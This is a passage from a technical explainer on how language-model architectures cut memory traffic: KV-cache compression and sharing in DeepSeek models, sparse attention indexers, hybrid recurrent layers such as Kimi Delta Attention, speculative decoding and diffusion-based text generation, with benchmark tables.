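61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

That is about a seventh of Llama's figure. Zhao and colleagues credit MLA with the reduction, but V3 also has half as many layers as Llama. Per layer, its figure is 3.6 times smaller. MLA also needs more arithmetic to expand the compressed list, and Zhao and colleagues note that MLA's calculations typically take up most of the running time with long inputs.

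A sliding window keeps the entries of only the most recent tokens, so the cache stops growing. The layer then has no direct access to anything older. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because each layer reads vectors that already contain something from the window before them. With a window of 128 tokens and 40 layers, the theoretical reach is about 5,000 tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites research that found the effective reach to be much shorter. (Recurrent layers, which also keep a state of fixed size, try to summarise the older text instead of dropping it.)

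Storing each number in fewer bits shrinks any of these caches further but introduces rounding errors. DeepSeek-V4 uses 8 bits for most of each entry and 16 for the numbers that carry position. V4.1-Flash uses 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values, so every group of 16 numbers gets its own 8-bit scale factor. DeepSeek applied the rounding later in training so that the model could adapt to it. The window caches stayed at 8 bits because they proved sensitive to rounding.

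### Reading only part of the record

Even a small entry takes time to read, and standard attention reads every entry for every token. Most of that reading contributes little. Hwang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by letting each key-value head read only 64 tokens of a 32,000-token input, in blocks chosen by how much attention they would receive. The model found every hidden fact in one retrieval task and scored 75% on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments. When Hwang removed the chosen blocks and let the model read everything else, the scores fell to 0% and 10%.

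A budget that small doesn't suit every task. With 64 tokens per head, the model failed to count the most frequent words in a text, a task that draws on evidence from the whole text. Qwen3-4B, another small model, scored 0% on problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, even when Hwang chose the blocks by computing their exact share of the attention. It needed 512 tokens to match its normal score. On inputs above 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2,048, about 2% of the text, matched full attention on average over eleven tasks.

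The difficulty is finding the right cache entries without reading every key, which would bring back much of the memory traffic. Hwang's method adds a small summary of each cache block to an existing model, and the summaries take up 4 to 10% of the cache's bytes. With an input of 512,000 tokens, the method cut the time per step from 18 milliseconds to 10.

DeepSeek trains the selector as part of the model and calls it an indexer. In the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) describes how it works. For V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, the steps are:

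1. As the text comes in, the layer merges the entries of every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model computes the weights from the tokens themselves.
2. For each merged entry, the layer also stores a short index key of 128 numbers at 4 bits each.
3. For each new token, the layer computes 64 short index queries.
4. It multiplies every index query with every index key, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the 64 results using weights that depend on the new token. This gives one score per merged entry.
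5. It picks the 512 entries with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention over them, together with the 128 most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

With h for the index queries of token t, and s for a merged entry, the fourth step is:

score(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ(t) · max(0, qₕ(t) · k(s))

The recent tokens need separate treatment because a token cannot read the merged entry of its own unfinished group of four.

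The final step takes a fixed amount of work, but the scoring still covers the whole input. Doubling the input doubles the scores per token and quadruples the total, so the method remains quadratic, though with a smaller constant. Only a quarter as many entries as tokens need a score, and an index query is a quarter as long as a full one, so the scoring takes a sixteenth of the multiplications, in a number format that needs less compute. An index key takes up about 68 bytes and a full entry 576, so at a million tokens each indexed layer reads about 17 MB of index keys per new token instead of 144 MB of entries.

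Every other layer of V4 skips the indexer. It merges 128 tokens into each entry, which leaves fewer than 8,000 entries for a million tokens, and reads them all. DeepSeek compares V4 with its previous model, V3.2, which had an indexer but no merging. At a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's operations per token and 7% of its cache. The larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations and 10% of the cache.

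### Why agents made the cache expensive

Once the indexer had reduced the arithmetic, storing and moving caches took up a larger share of the resources, and the spread of agents added to this. An agent calls tools such as a code editor or a search engine to complete a task, and the model needs the whole history again at every turn. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) cites earlier measurements which found that inputs grow, outputs are short and much of the earlier text is reused. *DualPath* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of turns that can reach a million tokens, where typically more than 95% of the input carries over from earlier turns.

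Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final history has 200,000 tokens, but a server without a stored cache would process 10.1 million in total, because it would reprocess the whole history at every turn. With a stored cache, it processes each token once and reloads entries for 9.9 million. *Improving Hit Ratios in LLM Serving* (2026) finds that providers charge at most a tenth as much for reloaded input as for new input. At exactly a tenth of the price, the reloaded tokens would still make up 83% of the agent's input bill.

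*Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) reports that cache reads made up 82.4% of total API cost. This matches the example partly by luck, since the example leaves out the price of output, but the cause is the same in both. Caching still saves money, and *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41 to 80% on long agent tasks at three providers.

Prices are only a rough guide to a provider's costs, but hardware research points the same way. *AgentKV* (2026) identifies cache capacity and memory bandwidth as major bottlenecks in serving agents, and *HBF Sucks?* reaches a similar conclusion.

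Much of the difficulty arises between turns. While a tool runs, the server can leave the cache in HBM, where it takes space from other users, or move it out and load it back later. With a 200,000-token history, Llama 3.1 405B's cache would be 103 GB and take two seconds to load over a 50 GB/s link, while V3's would be 14 GB and take 0.3 seconds. HBM and ordinary memory can hold only a small share of all these caches, according to *DualPath*, so operators move them to solid-state drives (SSDs).

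When space runs out, the server has to delete some cached data and recompute it later. Existing systems usually delete from the end of a sequence, because many requests share the same beginning. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, argue that agents need a different approach, since late tokens attend to a longer history and take more computation to recompute. Their system keeps the shared beginning and the most recent part, and deletes the middle from its start. Compared with SGLang, a widely used serving system, it cut the average wait for the first token by up to 60% when caches stayed on the GPU.

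### 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash around this workload. Its most visible change is that layers share caches. The first two of its 40 layers have only a sliding window. The other 38 also attend to the whole input, but only four of them create a long-range cache. Another four reuse an earlier layer's cache and select their own entries from it, and the remaining 30 reuse both the cache and an earlier layer's selection. Every layer still has its own queries and its own window. The drawback is that layers sharing a cache use the same stored representation of the text, even when their queries differ. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that using a single selection across the whole network limits performance, which is a reason to divide the layers into several groups.

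The published settings account for the size of the long-range cache exactly. An entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, which with scale factors makes 288 bytes, and its index key takes 68. Three of the four caches merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps an entry for every token:

(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

The windows add about 3 MB per user, however long the input. The next table compares four models at a million tokens. The figures for Llama 3.1 and V3 are hypothetical because neither model accepts inputs that long. The V4 figures are calculated from the layer settings.

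| Model | Cache per token | Held for 1M tokens | Read per new token at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.5 KB | 3.5 GB | about 0.45 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | about 0.18 GB |

V4.1-Flash reads mostly index keys, because the four layers that create caches still score the whole input. The four layers that pick their own entries search only a shortlist. The first of the upper layers scores everything and passes on at most 16,384 candidates, so the later searches take the same amount of computation at any input length. As a result, going from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the operations per generated token by only a quarter.

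A second change reduces the computation needed to read new input. In an ordinary transformer, every input token passes through all the layers, because each layer builds its cache from its own vectors. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers, which DeepSeek calls the decoder, take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Only the last 128 input tokens therefore need to go past layer 20, to fill the window caches. The model uses 8 billion active weights to read a token and 16 billion to write one, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. However, the upper layers can use older text only as layer 20 represented it.

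The last saving comes from storing less between turns. DeepSeek's V4 stored window caches on SSD along with the long-range cache, and the window caches took up nearly half the space. An agent that needs a window again needs it within minutes, so V4.1-Flash keeps windows briefly in ordinary memory and stores only the long-range cache for 72 hours or more. Rebuilding a lost window exactly would mean reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer, several thousand in all. V4.1-Flash reprocesses only the last 128, which rebuilds the window approximately. Leaving windows out of long-term storage, together with the smaller entries, cuts that storage to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

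### What the savings cost in quality

DeepSeek tested the models before their final training stages, so differences in later fine-tuning do not affect the scores. The next table combines results from the two technical reports.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 37B | 13B | 49B | 8B reading, 16B writing |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
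| HumanEval (coding) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

The models improved despite smaller caches, but the table doesn't isolate how much the smaller caches hurt quality, because the models also differ in size and training. V4.1-Flash has about twice as many stored weights as V4-Flash, even without its lookup tables, and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, with better data. A proper test would change only the attention design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the loss from 4-bit storage as marginal and the loss from approximate windows as negligible, but gives no scores for either.

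V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash by 6 points on exam questions and 10 on coding, but by only half a point on long documents, the task that depends most on the cache. Compression may cause a small loss of accuracy that is otherwise hidden. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models do better on this test, since V4-Pro is the largest model and leads by 6 points.

Retrieval tests on V4 found a similar limit. In one of them, MRCR, the model must find a particular item among similar ones in a long conversation. V4-Pro's scores were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. This does not prove that compression caused the decline, because the comparison did not include a version of V4 with full attention.

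On agent tasks, the finished V4.1-Flash improved much more. It solved 74.2% of the software problems in DeepSWE, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash and 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set that requires expert scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from the final training stages to better tasks and practice environments. But a model that lost track of long histories would struggle to benefit from them. In one series of training runs, scores on the longest tasks kept improving as the maximum input rose to a million tokens.

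DeepSeek's V4 report concedes that the design is relatively complex because the developers kept many components that had worked in early tests. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek warns that the indexer may pick the wrong entries and that the approximate windows may cause errors in untested cases. Because of the approximation, the same conversation can also produce slightly different internal values depending on where the server resumed from its stored cache. DeepSeek's tests found no systematic loss of ability, and the company plans more tests of long-range retrieval and of the points where a cached conversation resumes.

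## Why did recurrent designs lose, and why are they partly back?

Sparse attention reads only some of its stored entries, but it still stores one for every token or small group of tokens. A recurrent layer instead updates a fixed-size state with each new token, so it needs the same memory and reads the same number of bytes per token whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million. That should suit chips that are short of bandwidth. But transformers displaced recurrent networks after 2017, mainly because the older networks could not make full use of a parallel chip during training. Newer recurrent layers can train in parallel but still recall exact details poorly, so the large models that use them also keep some layers of full attention.

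### The older recurrent networks

A classic recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, h, as its only memory. At step t it updates the list from the previous one and from the vector x of the current token:

hₜ = tanh(W · hₜ₋₁ + U · xₜ)

W and U are weight matrices, the same at every step, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network predicts the next token from h alone.

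In a recurrent network, each step depends on the result of the previous one, so training on a 4,000-token passage takes 4,000 sequential steps. Each step multiplies a matrix by one vector, as in decoding. Engineers could train on many passages in parallel, but this didn't reduce the number of sequential steps. A transformer trains on all 4,000 positions at once.

Training also sends a correction signal, the gradient, back along the same chain. For the network to learn that a word at position 10 matters at position 110, the gradient must pass through 100 steps, each of which multiplies it by a similar factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 1/38,000 of the signal arrives. If it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduced this fading by adding to its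 memory instead of overwriting it. A transformer's residual stream does the same across its layers, as the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026).

The fixed size of the state also limited recurrent networks. Early neural translation systems packed a whole sentence into one vector before writing the translation, and they translated long sentences poorly. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues gave the network access to a separate vector for every source word, an early form of attention. The transformer then used attention without recurrence.

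### How recurrence became parallel

The tanh forces the steps into sequence, because two tanh steps do not simplify into one. Without it, and with the matrix A and the vector b computed from the current token, the update is linear in the old state:

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = A₂(A₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁) · h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip can combine the steps of a linear recurrence without knowing the initial state h₀. Combining steps is associative (the grouping doesn't affect the result), so the chip can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds of merging cover a million steps, and a second sweep of similar length recovers the state at every position. The network's non-linear functions go between layers, where they don't interfere with the merging.

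Researchers call layers of this kind state-space models, and Mamba (2023) is the best known. Merging would take a lot of computation if every A were a full matrix, so Mamba uses a diagonal one, which scales each number in the state separately. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these fast diagonal updates with richer ones that also mix the numbers in the state.

Linear attention reaches the same form by starting from attention and removing the softmax. Each earlier value v then counts in proportion to the raw match between its key k and the current query q:

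oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) · qₜ = Sₜ · qₜ

The product vkᵀ is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. The layer can add each token's table to a running total S as soon as the token arrives, without knowing the later queries, and then discard the token's key and value. Softmax prevents this because it divides each weight by a total that depends on the query.

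The drawback is that every read returns a blend of all the stored values. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that with keys of 128 numbers, some keys must overlap once the text passes 128 tokens, and a value then never comes back alone.

### The delta rule

Suppose a program sets x to 5 and later to 7, and the layer stores both under the same key. Linear attention adds them up and returns 12. A delta-rule layer checks what the state already returns for that key and writes only the difference:

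Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the old answer, 5, and the bracketed term is the correction, 2. The layer computes the write strength β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the next read for that key returns exactly 7.

Even so, a state that never forgets fills up with stale entries. Gated DeltaNet, a design used in Alibaba's Qwen models, multiplies the whole state by one number between 0 and 1 before each write. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses 128 such numbers, one for each component of the key. With D as the diagonal matrix that holds them, the rule becomes:

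Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ) kₜᵀ

Some columns of the state can keep their contents through a whole document while others clear within a few tokens. The update never amplifies the old state, which removes the main cause of exploding gradients. Gradients can still fade, but the layer learns how fast.

The new state still depends linearly on the old one, so the chip can process tokens in groups. Moonshot's software handles 16 tokens at a time as matrix products and updates the state once per group. A million-token input then takes 62,500 sequential updates instead of a million, and the result is the same. According to codepointer, an H100's matrix units perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the general-purpose circuits that would otherwise update the state token by token perform roughly 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers.

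### How much a fixed state can hold

One KDA state has 128 rows and 128 columns. At 16 bits per number, that gives:

128 × 128 × 16 = 262,144 bits

A random six-digit number carries about 20 bits, so a state of 262,144 bits can hold at most about 13,000 independent facts of that size, however long the input. Better training cannot raise this limit, because each distinct set of facts needs its own bit pattern and the number of patterns is fixed.

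Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, work out what happens beyond the limit. If a text contains N independent facts of b bits each and the state holds B bits, the average uncertainty that remains about a fact is at least:

b × (1 − B / (N·b))

If a text contains 100,000 facts of 20 bits each, the model is missing at least 17.4 bits per fact on average. It may still retain the gist of the text, but it cannot reproduce the numbers.

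Large models have many such states, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers with 96 heads each, for a total of 6,624 matrices that can hold 1.7 billion bits. Even at a generous 20 bits per token, a million-token input contains only 20 million bits. In theory, K3's recurrent layers could store its longest input more than 80 times over, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain why Moonshot kept full attention. In practice, it matters more that recurrent layers learn to use little of this capacity for exact recall.

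### What trained models actually recall

Chen and colleagues measured this in a preregistered test, fixing the pass marks in writing before they collected the data. Each text had 512 tokens and contained up to 128 facts, with distracting text in between. Each fact linked a key to a random 8-bit value, and at the end the model had to return the value for one key. The table gives the error rates with 128 facts, where guessing would fail 99.6% of the time.

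| Model | Numbers in the recurrent state | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent only | 64 | 0.994 |
| Recurrent only | 256 | 0.977 |
| Recurrent only | 1,024 | 0.854 |
| Recurrent plus attention over a short window | 64 | 0.995 |
| Recurrent plus one layer of full attention | 64 | 0.060, then 0.000 |

The last model narrowly missed its pass mark of 0.05 with the planned amount of training and reached 0.000 with twice as much. The recurrent models showed no sign of improving with longer training.

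The 128 facts contain 1,024 bits, which would just fit in 64 numbers of 16 bits. The largest recurrent model had 16 times that space but still failed 85% of the questions. Chen and colleagues estimate that the recurrent models used about 0.39 bits per number. Adding an attention layer restores recall that a small state alone could not provide, but the layer does this with a stored record that grows with the input, so the models compared do not have equal memory.

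These models had about a million weights or fewer, and training at that size is erratic. A two-layer model with only full attention failed on 91% of the questions, and half the runs with the smallest recurrent model never learned to store two facts. Larger public models show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues compared a transformer (Pythia), Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV, each with about 3 billion weights and trained on the same collection of text. When 16 facts appeared early in an input of 1,900 tokens, the transformer retrieved 34.5% of them, Mamba 5% and RWKV none. A smaller Mamba retrieved 6.5% of facts near the beginning and 32.6% of those near the end, as one would expect when new input keeps overwriting the model's state.

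### Ways around the limit

The capacity bound assumes that the model reads the text before it receives the question. If the question comes first, the model can store only the answer and ignore the other facts. A system can also reread the text with the question first, which takes as much computation as the first reading.

Tools and saved notes avoid the limit with fewer resources. An agent can write facts to a file and look them up later, so the size of its recurrent state no longer limits its total memory, but each lookup adds a delay. Notes that stay in the model's output help less, because a purely recurrent model reads them into the same fixed-size state.

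The difference between designs is also less clear when models can reason in text before answering. Chen and colleagues cite work by Rawat and colleagues that found no uniform advantage for hybrids in that setting. Hybrids were more robust on tasks that required a chain of updates, and transformers were more robust on plain retrieval.

Ordinary text may rarely push a model to its limit, since much of it is predictable and can be summarized with little loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how often real tasks combine many exact facts with long chains of updates. Full attention also has a weakness when keys look alike. In a version of the test that gave each key several values, the hybrid could only guess among them. Chen and colleagues found that in real documents, 87% of names were distinct enough to serve as keys, but only 56% of code identifiers and 51% of numeric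 IDs were.

### Hybrids against full attention

In the most direct comparison at a useful size, Moonshot trained several versions of a model with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi Linear*). One version used MLA, the compressed form of full attention, in every layer. The KDA hybrid repeated a pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer, and another hybrid used Gated DeltaNet as its recurrent layer.

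| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER (retrieval from long inputs) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2 (long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-input scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid won most tests but not all, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention on long inputs. So the choice of recurrent layer matters as much as whether to use one. At a million tokens, the KDA hybrid processed its input 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention model and generated output up to six times as fast. With inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the two models processed input at about the same speed.

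Moonshot also varied the mix in a smaller, 16-layer model, training every version with the same number of operations. The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of tokens the model is still choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Using three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer performs about as well as using one, and it needs less memory. A model with only one full-attention layer did worse than one with full attention in every layer. *Kimi Linear* reports no result for a model without full attention.

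Moonshot designed KDA, so evidence from other groups is valuable. Siems and colleagues, a largely academic team, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. KDA and their own variant of it both outperformed transformers at language modelling. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of models with 8 billion weights and matched training data, in which a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention did at least as well as both a transformer and a purely recurrent model. The purely recurrent model lagged on recall and copying. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion weights raised their maths scores by 2 to 6 points. The team then adopted KDA in the same three-to-one ratio, although they did not compare it with full attention.

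Converting a finished transformer gives less favourable results. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which researchers replaced some or all of the attention layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with Mamba-2 layers. The original model scored about 68% on the MMLU exam. A version that kept half of its attention layers scored 56%, one that kept a quarter scored 54%, and one that kept none scored 45%. Some of that loss may come from the conversion itself, since the new layers had to learn to imitate a model built for attention.

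Which layers keep full attention also matters. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a linear replacement for every attention layer, then give each layer an adjustable mix of the two. They tune all the mixes together on texts with hidden passkeys, penalizing the use of full attention, and keep full attention in the layers that still rely on it most. Choosing layers jointly produced better hybrids than using fixed patterns or scoring layers one at a time.

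It is less clear why a hybrid would beat full attention on quality as well as efficiency. One possible reason is that a recurrent layer can track a quantity that changes with every token. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to track the order of five objects through up to 40 reorderings. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate at 512 steps. An eight-layer transformer learned a simpler version, in which each step swaps two objects, but its accuracy fell to 3% at 64 steps. However, a delta-rule layer with β between 0 and 1, the range that production models use, also failed. Siems and colleagues show that allowing β up to 2 and negative forgetting factors lets a single KDA layer represent rotations, which improves this kind of tracking. Their variant performed about the same as ordinary KDA on language, so better tracking may not explain hybrids' gains on ordinary text.

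### Kimi K3

The largest hybrid with a published layout is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi's model page lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. A block of three KDA layers and one MLA layer repeats 23 times, followed by a final MLA layer. The decay in the KDA layers also encodes which tokens are recent, so the MLA layers don't need separate position information. In Moonshot's test of a 48-billion-weight model, the hybrid averaged 54.5 on long inputs without that separate information and 51.8 with it.

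By codepointer's count, K3's recurrent layers use 232 MB of memory per user at any input length, including small buffers for the latest tokens. The MLA layers add 27.6 KB per token. The next table compares K3's memory use with that of the same model using MLA in all 93 layers.

| Input length | K3 | MLA in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.51 GB | 1.1 GB |
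| 100,000 tokens | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 27.9 GB | 107 GB |

Chen and colleagues count slightly fewer numbers per MLA entry, which would put the MLA share at 24.6 GB for a million tokens. With either count, the hybrid saves memory only when the input is longer than about 3,000 tokens.

KDA saves bandwidth only on longer inputs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each KDA head moves about 131 KB per generated token, because it reads its whole state and writes it back in 32-bit numbers. That comes to 0.87 GB across 6,624 heads, regardless of input length. The 69 MLA layers that KDA replaced would together read 79 KB for each earlier token, so the recurrent layers move less data only when the input is longer than about 11,000 tokens. The recurrent layers also perform less than one operation per byte, so they are as memory-bound as the attention they replace.

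The recurrent state also makes stored conversations harder to reuse. With an ordinary cache, a server can keep the entries up to any token and continue from there. The server cannot rewind a recurrent state, and saving a copy after every token of a million-token input would take 232 TB. The serving software vLLM instead saves a copy about every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, since an agent's next turn usually continues from there. The regular copies add about 7 GB for a million tokens, a quarter of the size of the MLA cache. Even so, Kimi reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from its cache.

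K3 still needs 27.6 KB of cache per token, about 30 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although K3 is much larger and has more than twice as many layers. On long inputs, nearly all of this cache comes from the quarter of K3's layers that use full attention. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 KDA layers and switches the other 24 to sparse attention, which Raschka describes as selecting up to 2,048 earlier tokens per query. The chip then reads far less of the cache for each new token, but the cache still grows with the input.

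## Which designs do extra arithmetic to save memory traffic?

Sparse experts, sparse attention and recurrent layers all reduce the number of bytes a model reads for each token. Other designs try to get more out of each read, since a chip that decodes for one user has arithmetic to spare. The speed for that user is:

tokens per second = tokens produced per pass ÷ seconds per pass

Ordinary decoding produces one token per pass through all the model's layers. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens and checks them in a single pass. Diffusion models fill in a whole block of text and refine it over several passes. Looped models still write one token at a time but run the same layers repeatedly, so they do more computation with each stored weight.

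### Guessing ahead and checking

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model processes all of them in one pass. It can do this because the proposed tokens already exist, like the tokens of a prompt in prefill. The pass yields the main model's own probabilities at every position. The serving software then goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with this probability:

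min(1, main model's probability ÷ draft model's probability)

At the first rejected token, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a corrected token. If the whole draft is accepted, the pass produces one additional token. Every pass therefore produces at least one token.

The rule preserves the main model's output probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the main model gives them 30% and 70%. The software accepts half of the "cat" proposals, which leaves "cat" at 30%. It accepts every "dog" proposal and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", which brings "dog" to 70%.

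If each drafted token has a chance a of acceptance once all the earlier ones have passed, a draft of k tokens yields on average:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

| Tokens drafted | a = 50% | a = 80% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Long drafts only pay off if the guesses are good. At 50% acceptance, no draft of any length gets past two tokens per pass.

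The example chip needs 7 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-weight model. With one user and five drafted tokens at 80% acceptance, checking six positions still takes 7 milliseconds, because the read takes longer than the arithmetic. If drafting adds 1 millisecond, the user gets a token every 2.2 milliseconds instead of every 7. With 50 users, the arithmetic units are already busy without drafting. With drafting, the chip must process 300 positions per step, which takes 42 milliseconds, and each user gets a token every 11 milliseconds. This is slower than without drafting, because more than a third of the arithmetic goes into positions that produce no output.

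### From one drafted token to five

DeepSeek-V3 uses one extra layer to draft a single token, a method called multi-token prediction (MTP). Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80 to 90% of the drafted tokens and generates text 1.8 times as fast, about what the formula predicts. Total throughput falls slightly, but drafting also enlarges the batch, which helps a mixture-of-experts model.

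DeepSeek launched V4 with the same one-token draft because fixed drafts of three or five tokens lowered throughput under heavy load. Two weeks later it switched to the system described in *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which drafts up to five tokens and sets how many to check for each request.

A drafter that writes one token at a time takes longer for longer drafts, so it has to be small. A parallel drafter fills every position in one pass, so it can have more layers, but it picks each token independently of the others. Where the text could continue with "of course" or "no problem", it may produce "of problem". In chat tests on a small Qwen model, the parallel drafter's first token was accepted 72% of the time, against 53% for the sequential drafter's. By the end of the draft, the parallel drafter's rate had fallen to 63% and the sequential drafter's had risen to 74%. DSpark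 runs a parallel drafter, then uses a small learned table to adjust the scores at each position based on the previous token. With DSpark and seven-token drafts, the same Qwen model produced 5.6 tokens per pass on maths, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on chat.

DSpark also estimates each drafted token's chance of surviving, which is its own acceptance rate multiplied by the rates of all earlier tokens. The scheduler ranks all users' drafted tokens by this chance and admits them in that order until expected output per second stops rising. A token with a 30% chance is worth checking when arithmetic units would otherwise idle, but not when it takes the place of another user's token. In moderate traffic the scheduler checks four to six positions per request, and fewer as the load grows.

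On live traffic and at the same total throughput, V4-Flash users got their text 60 to 85% faster than with one-token drafts, and V4-Pro users 57 to 78% faster. These gains depend on idle arithmetic capacity, which is common even in a large commercial service. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek's batches usually stay well below the size that would saturate the GPUs, because the KV caches limit how many requests fit and there are not always enough requests waiting.

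Speculative decoding is now part of ordinary decoding. It doesn't change the main model or its output probabilities, so a developer can add or improve it at any time. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek dropped MTP from the main training run and trained a DSpark drafter afterwards. Speculative decoding still wastes work on text that is hard to predict, because the system computes the full draft and then discards most of it.

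### Refining a whole block

A diffusion language model starts from noise and turns it into text. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight example with 25.2 billion weights, 3.8 billion of them active, which Google made by retraining an ordinary model, Gemma 4. It writes 256 tokens at a time:

1. The software fills the block with random tokens.
2. The model reads the earlier text and the whole block, with every position attending to every other, and predicts all 256 tokens.
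3. The software keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
4. The model repeats the prediction, and can still change tokens it kept before. It stops when its predictions are confident and no longer change, or after 48 passes.
5. One more pass adds the finished block to the KV cache, and the next block begins.

A block of 256 tokens takes about 12 passes plus a final one, so the model produces about 20 tokens per pass. The extra arithmetic comes from putting each token through the model about 13 times instead of once. On an H100 with a single user, a pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. Most of the added time comes from the mixture-of-experts layers, where a block needs about 84 of the 128 experts and a single token needs 8. A dense model doesn't have this slowdown because it reads all its weights in either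 case.

DiffusionGemma reached 1,479 tokens per second in this setting, while Gemma 4 reached 204, or 303 with speculative decoding. The table compares their scores when all models reason before answering. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from the startup Inception Labs. Google measured its speed through Inception's public service, so the hardware is unknown.

| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Mercury 2 |
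|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (contest maths) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 | 600 |

The retrained weights can still write one token at a time, which helps separate the loss caused by diffusion from the loss caused by retraining. In contest maths, running the model this way recovers 15 of the 19 lost points, so diffusion accounts for most of the drop. In coding, most of the loss remains, so the retraining probably caused it.

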